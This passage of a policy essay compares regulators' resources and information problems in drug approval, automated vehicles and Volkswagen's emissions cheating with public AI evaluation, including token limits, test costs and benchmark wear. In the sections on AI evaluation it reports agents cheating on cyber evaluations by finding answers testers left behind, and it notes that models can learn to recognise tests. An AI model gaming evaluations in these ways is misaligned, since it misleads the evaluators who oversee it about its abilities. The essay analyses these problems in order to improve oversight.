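For most new drugs, the FDA promises to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months of receiving them and 90% of priority ones within 8. The Chamber of Commerce quotes the same figures as median approval times, which suggests that reviewers often use all the time they have.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that companies were more likely to withdraw a drug for safety reasons if regulators had approved it in the last two months before a review deadline. The odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times those for drugs approved at other times, but because the sample was small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

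FDA staff replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but stood by the conclusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* gives his corrected numbers for 1993 to 2005. Severe safety problems emerged with 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13), compared with 5% of 226 others (about 11). The dispute about errors matters because the difference would no longer have been statistically significant if four of the 13 had belonged in the safe category.

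A follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that this study also contained clear errors and left out obvious confounders (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). For example, a drug that is hard to judge may take a reviewer until the deadline and may also be more dangerous. If so, giving the reviewer another month would not necessarily help.

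Evidence from other countries' approvals helps avoid this problem. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug regulators around the world approve more drugs before informal deadlines, such as the December holidays, and that these drugs have more adverse effects. An approaching deadline doesn't make a drug harder to judge, so hurried reviews are a more likely explanation, although companies could time their applications to suit the calendar.

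Hurrying has probably caused some harm, but these studies don't establish how much of it is due to user fees. Regulators also hurry before holidays, which have nothing to do with the fees. The suspected harm comes from the deadlines attached to the fees, while the fees themselves paid for more reviewers. Congress could have charged the fees without promising a date for each decision, and lawmakers would face the same choice with any levy on AI developers.

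### Reviewers who left for industry

A reviewer might also go easy on companies in the hope of working for one. Bien and Prasad (2016) used LinkedIn and other public records to follow 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 26 of them left the agency and that 15 went on to work or consult for the industry (58% of those who left and 27% of all the reviewers).

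In The Scientist's *From FDA to Industry*, Prasad suggests that the prospect of an industry job may make reviewers more inclined "to get along, to move things through". The study found no impropriety. It followed reviewers' careers but did not compare the decisions of those who later joined industry with the decisions of those who stayed. It is also unsurprising that specialists in cancer drugs would go to companies that make them. As with the financial regulators' staff, the figures could mean that companies valued people who had been thorough.

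The approval process also limits what one lenient reviewer can do, because statisticians, doctors and inspectors examine different parts of the application. That protection is weaker if they all hope for jobs in the same industry.

### Better pay and heavy losses

Congress has given the FDA ways to compete for these people. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 let it hire scientists and other specialists outside the usual federal process and pay them up to $400,000, which is the president's salary and about twice the general federal ceiling. The user fee formula also adds $4 million a year for hiring and keeping scientific and technical staff, but that is less than $800 for each full-time post in drug review.

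Better pay could not prevent the losses of 2025, many of which the government caused. In April that year, the health secretary announced cuts that included about 3,500 FDA jobs, and other staff took early retirement. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*, reports that the FDA's drug centre lost 1,093 more people than it hired in fiscal 2025, after gaining 259 the year before. The biologics centre, which handles products such as vaccines and gene therapies, had a net loss of 224. One analyst told Eglovitch that the two centres had shrunk from 7,400 employees to 6,100 in a year, and that the remaining staff would have to be 20% more productive to do the same work. The FDA later said it had lost one-fifth of its review staff in 2025, according to Gingery (2026), in *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*.

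The agency had money for replacements. It carried $414 million of unspent user fees into fiscal 2026, up from $297 million a year earlier. But hiring was slow. The FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates* show that by the end of 2025 the biologics centre had filled only 8 of the 29 fee-funded posts left vacant from the previous year. In November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also had no permanent head. Makary had resigned in May, and on 1 December Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reported that some analysts expected the FDA to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term.

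The measured effects on reviews have been modest so far. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024 and was on course to meet eight of ten for fiscal 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025) reports an investment bank's finding that the agency missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of 4%. BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026) counts 56 new therapies approved in 2025, down from 59 in 2024.

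The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) found, more reassuringly, that reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 new drugs in one count of 2025 approvals. But that analysis included only approved drugs, so it left out any application still waiting at the end of the year. Most of the 2025 figures also come too early to show the full effect of the staff losses, because more than half of the departures took effect in the last quarter of the fiscal year. Fierce Pharma's *Former CBER director warns FDA staff cuts could upend drug review timelines* (2025) reported that a former head of the biologics centre expected reviews to suffer from 2026 or 2027.

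These numbers measure speed and volume, not whether the decisions were right. Because the company carries the burden of proof, a shortage of reviewers should cause delays before it causes bad approvals. But the FDA has promised to meet its deadlines, and a reviewer with a fifth more work can meet them by checking less. If that is happening, the evidence may take years to appear, as it did with the drugs in Carpenter's study.

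### What the model needs

For new drugs, the FDA's experience contradicts the fifth premise, because the agency's legal powers make up for most of what it lacks in money. Those powers work well only when the regulator and the firm can agree on what to measure, the product stays the same after testing, and the regulator can refuse approval, three conditions that are largely missing for frontier AI.

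A drug company and the FDA can agree that fewer deaths would count as success. There is no comparable agreement on how much help with a biological weapon, or how much skill at breaking into networks, would make an AI model too dangerous to release, so developers mostly set such limits for themselves. A pivotal trial also tests for a benefit that should appear in many patients, whereas in a safety case for a model, developers have to show that something rare and harmful will not happen. That is closer to looking for a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, which is the part of drug testing that pivotal trials do worst.

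A tablet sold five years after approval should have the same active ingredient as the tablets in the trial, and the company needs the FDA's consent for major manufacturing changes. AI developers often update their models and the safeguards around them, though they could keep a model's files unchanged. Customers connect a model to new tools or let it work for longer, and either change can make it more capable than it was in the test. Anyone with the skill can retrain an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

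Neither AISI nor its American counterpart can block a model's release. The EU AI Office comes closer, because the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the developer doesn't need approval to start selling, so the Office has to find or at least suspect a problem before it can intervene. FDA reviewers, by contrast, can wait for better evidence.

Within a year or two, a legislature could give an evaluator the power to refuse approval. Agreeing on which outcomes to measure will probably take longer, because researchers don't yet know which test results predict serious harm. Until they do, the evaluator might have to rely on the developer's choice of measure, much as the German supervisors relied on the banks' models.

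## Automated vehicles and tests the maker can foresee

An American carmaker can sell a new car without the prior approval that a drug company needs for a new drug. The carmaker itself certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes those standards, can buy cars to test and can order a recall if it finds a defect.

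The standards mostly cover equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) lists standards for brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns. An automated driving system is the sensors and software that drive a vehicle without human help, at least in certain places and conditions. No federal standard yet sets out how well such a system has to drive, and NHTSA doesn't approve these systems before sale. Some states do require permission, and California issues separate permits for testing and for carrying passengers.

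NHTSA therefore learns about automated driving mainly from what goes wrong on the road, and the companies hold most of the records. If it introduces a driving test, the companies will know what the test involves before they build the cars. More money alone would not solve either problem.

### What companies must report

NHTSA has the legal power to demand information from carmakers. Since 2021 it has used that power to make companies report crashes involving automated driving, under an order it has amended three times. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes the current version, which took effect in June 2025.

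A company must report a crash if the system was driving at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. It has five days to report the crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or a vehicle had to be towed. It includes other crashes that damage property in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something rather than being struck.

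Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. NHTSA relaxed the deadline partly because its own staff often didn't follow up for several days. It says companies usually contact it right after a notable crash anyway. It now estimates that the order requires 19,208 hours of work a year across all companies, the equivalent of about nine full-time jobs.

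The amendment also narrowed the rules for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human watches the road. Consumer Reports objected that companies no longer have to report a crash involving one of these systems if the only serious consequence was a tow.

The order has never required companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so NHTSA can count a company's crashes but often can't calculate its crash rate. The order also covers only crashes, so a company would not have to report a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching anything. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

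The companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read these descriptions and identify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the points of contact that the companies recorded in standard fields showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other. The model reached the same conclusion from the descriptions in only 7 of them. Model error may explain some of this gap, but the model made far more mistakes on these crashes than on the rest. In at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the description also did not mention that anyone was hurt.

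### The agency's staff and the companies' data

NHTSA grew from about 600 employees to about 800 under President Biden, and set up a small team to oversee automated vehicles. In February 2025, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group dismissed three of the team's roughly seven members, according to Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025). Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* reports that several were vulnerable because they were new to government and so had less job protection. One of the dismissed engineers said the number of federal staff who could properly understand a company's safety case was "almost nonexistent".

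Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting group, also runs Tesla, which NHTSA was investigating. Responding to criticism, the agency said it would enforce the law on all manufacturers and noted that its payroll had grown under the previous administration (Fortune, 2025). But the agency has since shrunk to fewer staff than it had before that growth. The Congressional Research Service puts the number at 554 in January 2026, down 30% from 790 in 2024.

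Senator Maria Cantwell said that NHTSA had launched 41% fewer recall investigations in the year of the cuts than in 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*). Cantwell is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, and the number of investigations can fall for other reasons, but a drop that large would be expected at an agency that had lost so many people. As with the FDA's losses in 2025, the government removed the staff itself, without any company having to outbid it.

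The companies have far more to work with. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and more than 20 billion miles in simulation by 2021. Engineers can use a simulator to replay a near miss thousands of times with a slightly faster cyclist or a wetter road. NHTSA is still studying how to check whether simulators are accurate. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it was also developing tests that mix real and virtual objects, and an independent recorder that would measure what a vehicle does on each trip.

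### What an outsider can check in Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes a running study of its crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It divides the crashes it reported to NHTSA by the miles its cars drove without a human driver. It compares this rate with one for human drivers in the same areas, which it calculates from police records and traffic estimates, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. Both rates exclude motorways.

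| Crashes per million miles, through 2025 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | −92% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |

A later update covering more than 220 million miles put the reduction in serious crashes at 94% (CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026)).

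Waymo lets anyone download its mileage and the report numbers of the crashes it counted, so an outsider can look up the same crashes in NHTSA's files and redo the calculation. The data on human drivers comes from public records. Some of Waymo's choices affect the result. For instance, it raises the human injury crash rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 73% instead of 82%.

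Nobody outside Waymo can check the mileage directly, but only a very large error would reverse the result. Waymo's injury rate implies about 121 crashes. Human drivers would have that many in 31 million miles, so Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold or hidden more than 500 injury crashes. Most of those crashes would have left police reports, hospital records or complaints from other drivers.

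The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of hundreds of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The reduction was smaller than Waymo's partly because they counted less serious crashes. They also compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, which may have made the reduction look smaller. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix.

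This check still depended on Waymo, the only company to publish its driverless mileage. Nearly all the crash descriptions contained redactions, and the companies had blacked out some completely. Three researchers had to work through the descriptions by hand, and concluded that the method could not keep up with the growth of robotaxis.

Jang's study didn't need mileage data, so it could include every company. It compared the types of crashes involving automated vehicles and human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This fits Waymo's description of a cautious driver, although a car that often brakes suddenly could produce a similar ratio. Without mileage data, a study of this kind can't show whether a company's vehicles crash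 too often.

About half of the Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, which improves the injury figures because there were fewer people to hurt. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

The study is least informative about rare disasters and recent changes. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 38 expected from human drivers. Even allowing generously for luck, that is a reduction of about three-quarters. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, which implies only about two deaths over the distance Waymo had driven. Waymo pools the data from all its software versions. If a new version doubled the injury rate over its first million miles, it would add less than one crash to the total of 121, and nobody would notice. Waymo uses its own internal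 safety case to decide whether each version is ready, and the published crash data can't replace that evidence.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

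Cruise staff met officials from the city, the state and NHTSA the next day. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play the whole recording in several meetings, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it. The staff had decided to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

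The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and within days the company stopped driverless operations across the country.

Cruise later agreed to pay fines of $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The three fines total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the suspension almost certainly cost General Motors much more than the fines did. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

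The officials needed a few more seconds of video, which Cruise already had, so a larger testing budget would not have helped them. The reporting order gave NHTSA a right to the facts, and California could impose a grave penalty by withdrawing a permit. But the case came to light partly because there was a victim, a crowded street and several agencies that could compare information. If Cruise had left a similar detail out of its account of a minor crash, officials might never have found out. An independent recorder of the kind NHTSA is developing would reduce this risk, as long as the company didn't control the data.

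### NASA's search of Toyota's software

NHTSA has sometimes coped with a shortage of experts by borrowing them. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Many drivers suspected that the electronic throttle, which turns pedal movements into commands to the engine, was also making cars accelerate by themselves. NHTSA had few people who could examine the throttle's software, so in 2010 it asked NASA engineers to do it.

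The NASA team had access to more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software. It analysed the code, tested parts from cars whose owners had complained, and exposed vehicles to electromagnetic radiation to see whether interference could open the throttle. After ten months it reported no electronic fault likely to explain the dangerous cases of high-speed acceleration. It did find that two particular faults in the pedal sensors, occurring together, could open the throttle without setting off a warning, but it found no sign in warranty records that this had happened on the road. It also cautioned that the system was too complicated to prove free of faults, so its findings did not rule out an electronic cause.

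In 2013 a software expert hired by the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma lawsuit, who had spent much longer with Toyota's code, testified that it had defects that could make a car accelerate. The jury found against Toyota, which denied that its software was to blame and then settled. The verdict doesn't prove what caused the crash, but the dispute shows how much the result of a search for defects can depend on the searcher's time and skill.

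NASA's help made up for the staff NHTSA lacked, and NHTSA didn't have to pay industry salaries. But that help would have been useless without the code, and examining code can't reveal what a company has concealed elsewhere. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge and admitted misleading the public about the floor mats and sticking pedals.

### Volkswagen and the official test

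Unlike American safety standards, emissions rules require a carmaker to get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. To qualify, the model must pass a laboratory test on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. Using the same schedule for every car makes results comparable, but it also lets a manufacturer prepare a car for that schedule alone.

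From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The software monitored signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the car switched on its full pollution controls. On the road it cut them back, and the engine emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

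The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, unintentionally began the exposure of Volkswagen's emissions cheating. It gave a small team at West Virginia University about $70,000 to measure diesel cars on American roads, expecting them to be cleaner than European ones. By comparison, Volkswagen spent around €13 billion on research and development in 2014. The team put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them around California, taking one of the Volkswagens as far as Seattle.

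| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Mostly within the limit |

Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California state laboratory. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the equipment was faulty or that the limit was impossible to meet on real roads.

The team published its results in May 2014. It had measured the pollution but not found the software. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a supposed repair, but California's air regulator tested them again and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3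 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

The $70,000 was enough because the flaw showed up on almost every ordinary drive, so more runs would have added little. Anyone could buy the car, so the team could fit its equipment without Volkswagen's permission, but it needed a test the company hadn't prepared for. Any fault in Toyota's software, by contrast, would have appeared very rarely, and even full access to the code was not enough to establish whether there was one.

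Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. An evaluator therefore can't rule out the problem by showing that the developer is honest.

### Driving tests and the British law

The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, from September 2026, promises the first federal standards for how well automated vehicles drive. A planned rule on the Office of Management and Budget's list would seek comments on how to assess automated driving with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable".

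Repeatable tests are fair to companies, which could otherwise fail because of an examiner's mood. But they also give companies the opportunity Volkswagen had to tailor cars to the test, even if they don't intend to cheat. Engineers who know that a child will step out from behind a parked van when the car is going 30 miles an hour will naturally make sure the car handles that scene, perhaps at the expense of others. NHTSA could publish the general rules but vary the speed, the lighting and the child's position on the day of the test. Virtual pedestrians would make this cheap. NHTSA could also compare the test results with crashes on the road, as the West Virginia team compared laboratory results with real driving.

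A new standard will take time. By its latest count, NHTSA had completed 38 of the 57 rules Congress ordered in three transport laws since 2012.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a vehicle can legally drive itself, and the company behind the vehicle takes responsibility for how it drives. The company must share safety information with the authorities, both to obtain authorisation and afterwards. Withholding relevant safety information or giving false information is a crime, and both the company and its senior managers can be prosecuted. American prosecutors had to use a general law on false reports against Cruise. The British offence would fit such a case more directly, and it also covers omissions from a company's application.

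Most of this has yet to take effect. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government must write detailed regulations before the main scheme can start. In June 2025 it set a target of the second half of 2027, and planned to let companies run small pilot services under separate permits from spring 2026.

The Act also requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's study compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. So even if a company published figures as good as Waymo's and gave a British official full access to its data, the official might not be able to tell from these whether its cars met the legal standard.

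## Computing power and expert-written tests in AI evaluation

Waymo's cars produce safety data every time they carry a passenger. An evaluator that tests an AI model before release has no such record, so it has to set the model tasks and pay for the computing the model uses. Few people can write tasks hard enough to show what the model can do. Developers hire the same experts and have far more computing power than any public evaluator. If the third premise is right, public findings about AI should therefore be less accurate, and if the fourth is also right, the errors should favour the developers.

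### Why a score depends on the token limit

Test-time compute is the computing a model may use while it works on a task. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. An agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, uses tokens quickly because it re-reads the record of its work before each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the agent has read about 5 million tokens in total. Evaluators therefore set a limit, and an agent that reaches it fails the task even if it was about to succeed.

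An evaluator that records how many tokens a model had used when it solved each task can plot the share of tasks solved against tokens used. A published score is one point on that curve. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the score is only a minimum for what the model could achieve with more tokens.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. They solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the tokens doubled. Until late 2025, many models stopped improving after far fewer tokens, so a low limit had little effect on evaluators' results.

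AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the July 2026 briefing that warned about cheap tests, expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model has an 80% chance of finishing. On narrow cyber tasks, the frontier horizon rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. At the low limit, the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, reaching 14 hours would have taken another 13 months, so the low limit made the frontier look more than a year less advanced than it was.

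Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens. Among models from the previous year, AISI found that the horizon's upward trend was about 60% steeper at the high token limit. Testing at a low limit therefore underestimates both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

Cyber tasks might be unusual, because an agent can often see at once whether it has broken in. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five other benchmarks (standard collections of tasks). They ran ten attempts at each task and, in half of them, told the model whether its answers were correct. The gains below are averages across the models.

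| Benchmark | Usual token limit | AISI's limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

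The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual limits were already high. AISI's briefing reports a gain of about 25% on them, but measures it from a starting point of 1 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. This may be because a model can run its own code to see whether it works but has no similar way to check medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the automatic grader or their scaffold could be the cause.

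*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence against AISI's view. It tested ten leading models and found that longer runs stopped helping after a point. But it left out methods that compress the record of an agent's work, and AISI's software used one, having the model replace the older part of the record with a summary once it grew past 130,000 tokens. Without such a method, an agent on a long task may lose track of its task or run out of space for the record, and the tester may mistake a weakness of the scaffold for a limit of the model.

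An evaluator could also use the same number of tokens for many short attempts. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. One long attempt therefore uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If each short attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%, so short attempts would seem to be the better use of tokens.

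Real tasks seldom behave like that, because an average success rate of 5% can combine tasks the model often solves with others it can never finish in time. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total computing power. The short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Evaluators need long runs to test work with many steps, which includes most dangerous cyber attacks.

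### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator. The relation was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person eight times as long therefore needs between four and eight times as many tokens. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that show how much the most capable models have improved. For example, The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

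Individual tasks vary widely around this line, and extending it is risky. AISI's rule of thumb is that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. Even with k at 1.0, the formula predicts that a 40-hour task needs only 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so it fits the rule only if the one-hour task takes at least 25 million. The Last Ones suggests a much lower figure. However, AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks.

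Even so, the relation gives a rough idea of how quickly testing costs could grow. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold in a year, and the tokens needed to test it grow by a factor of 3.5 to 6. The pace is uncertain. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

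### What the longer runs cost

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks and runs each ten times. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, the 1,000 runs use at most 2.5 billion tokens, and with a limit of 50 million they use at most 50 billion. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, the evaluation would cost up to $12,500 at the lower limit and up to $250,000 at the higher one.

Developers charge separately for new input, output, and text the model re-reads, known as cached input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for new input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, except that cached input costs $0.40. If 95% of an agent's tokens are cached input, 4% new input and 1% output, a million tokens cost about $0.91 with Fable and $1.10 with Astra, excluding any charge for storing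 the text. This mix is an assumption, but a plausible one, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put a 100-million-token run on two older Claude models at about $85, or $0.85 per million.

| Model | Price per million tokens | 1,000 runs, 2.5 million limit | 1,000 runs, 50 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $5.00 | $12,500 | $250,000 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $3.70 | $9,250 | $185,000 |
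| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.10 | $2,750 | $55,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.91 | $2,275 | $45,500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $0.012 | $30 | $595 |

The table includes GPT-6 Cyber because an evaluator can't always measure dangerous abilities with the ordinary product. Fable's safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, so a tester who only bought tokens would partly be measuring the wrong model. OpenAI sells its cyber model through a trusted-access programme at more than three times Astra's price. Anthropic has a similar verification programme for its cyber versions, so an evaluator needs the developer's permission as well as the money in both cases.

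The totals for the high limit are maximums, since a run ends early if the agent succeeds or gives up. AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 on average in early 2026, and none cost as much as $60. At $10 each, 1,000 runs cost $10,000.

No public evaluator would struggle to pay for one such test, but a year's programme might cover ten models, five kinds of risk, three scaffolds, and versions with and without safeguards, which makes 300 tests. At Fable's price, they would cost at most $680,000 at the low limit and $13.7 million at the high one, or about $3 million if runs averaged $10. The $13.7 million maximum is about a sixth of AISI's £66 million budget, but it exceeds the $10 million that Congress gave the American centre and is more than twice what IFP allowed for computing in its fully equipped evaluator. If the limit rose to 200 million tokens, the maximum would reach $55 million.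 AISI's *Optimal stopping* says some frontier evaluations already need hundreds of millions of tokens.

Developers mostly outspend AISI on computing power rather than outbid it, because AISI can buy tokens at the published price no matter how many the developer uses. The developer also pays only what its own computers cost to run. Finding an unknown ability requires searching, so the developer can still learn things from its extra runs that AISI doesn't know.

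### Which way the errors fall

An under-resourced run is a test that a model fails only because the evaluator stopped it too early. In the results, this failure looks the same as a lack of ability.

On AISI's curves, this error can only understate a model's success rate. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as unsuccessful until the model first gave a correct answer and as successful from then on, so more tokens could raise the measured success rate but not lower it. In a test of how well a model can break into networks, stopping early makes the model look less capable and so less dangerous. A search for ways around a model's safeguards has the same bias, since a tester who stops too soon reports that the safeguards held.

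A low score helps a developer that would otherwise have to delay a release or add safeguards, but it can hurt one that sells the ability being tested. Anthropic's product page for Fable, for example, advertises cybersecurity results, including those of its less restricted sister model, Mythos 5.2, because customers pay for that ability. It is therefore safer to limit the fourth premise to the claim that cheap tests understate danger than to claim that they always serve the firm.

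Testing can also make a model look too capable. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent might, for example, find the answer in a file the tester left behind instead of breaking into the network. A shortage of computing power lowers scores, but a shortage of people to read transcripts can raise them, because cheating that nobody notices is counted as success.

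Letting a model answer repeatedly can also inflate its score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each was correct, and 9 points when it did not. Allowing repeated answers with feedback is reasonable for many cyber tests, because an attacker learns quickly whether a break-in has worked. But someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen might wait weeks for a result, and each failure would use up money and materials.

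Some models also use longer runs poorly. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and an ordinary patient could not have told which to trust. A score based on the best of many answers measures what a model can produce, which matters most when the user can recognise success.

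AISI now tests models at several compute budgets and reports how the difficulty of the hardest task they can solve changes with the budget. If that difficulty has stopped rising, a reader can be more confident that a failure reflects the model's ability rather than too small a budget. This improves reporting at little cost, but the evaluator still has to pay for enough long runs to see the difficulty level off.

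### Why good test questions wear out

Using more tokens does not help if the tasks are too easy. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) describe mathematically how a test stops being informative. A question distinguishes between frontier models only if it is new to them and about as hard as the best models can manage. They all pass much easier questions and fail much harder ones.

In their model, the usefulness of a question is

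d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of frontier models, and z is how far the question has leaked, from 0 (secret) to 1 (fully exposed). The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability and falls away on both sides. The test's validity, B, is the weighted sum of d over all its questions. Random error in the scores is proportional to 1/B, so halving the validity doubles the error.

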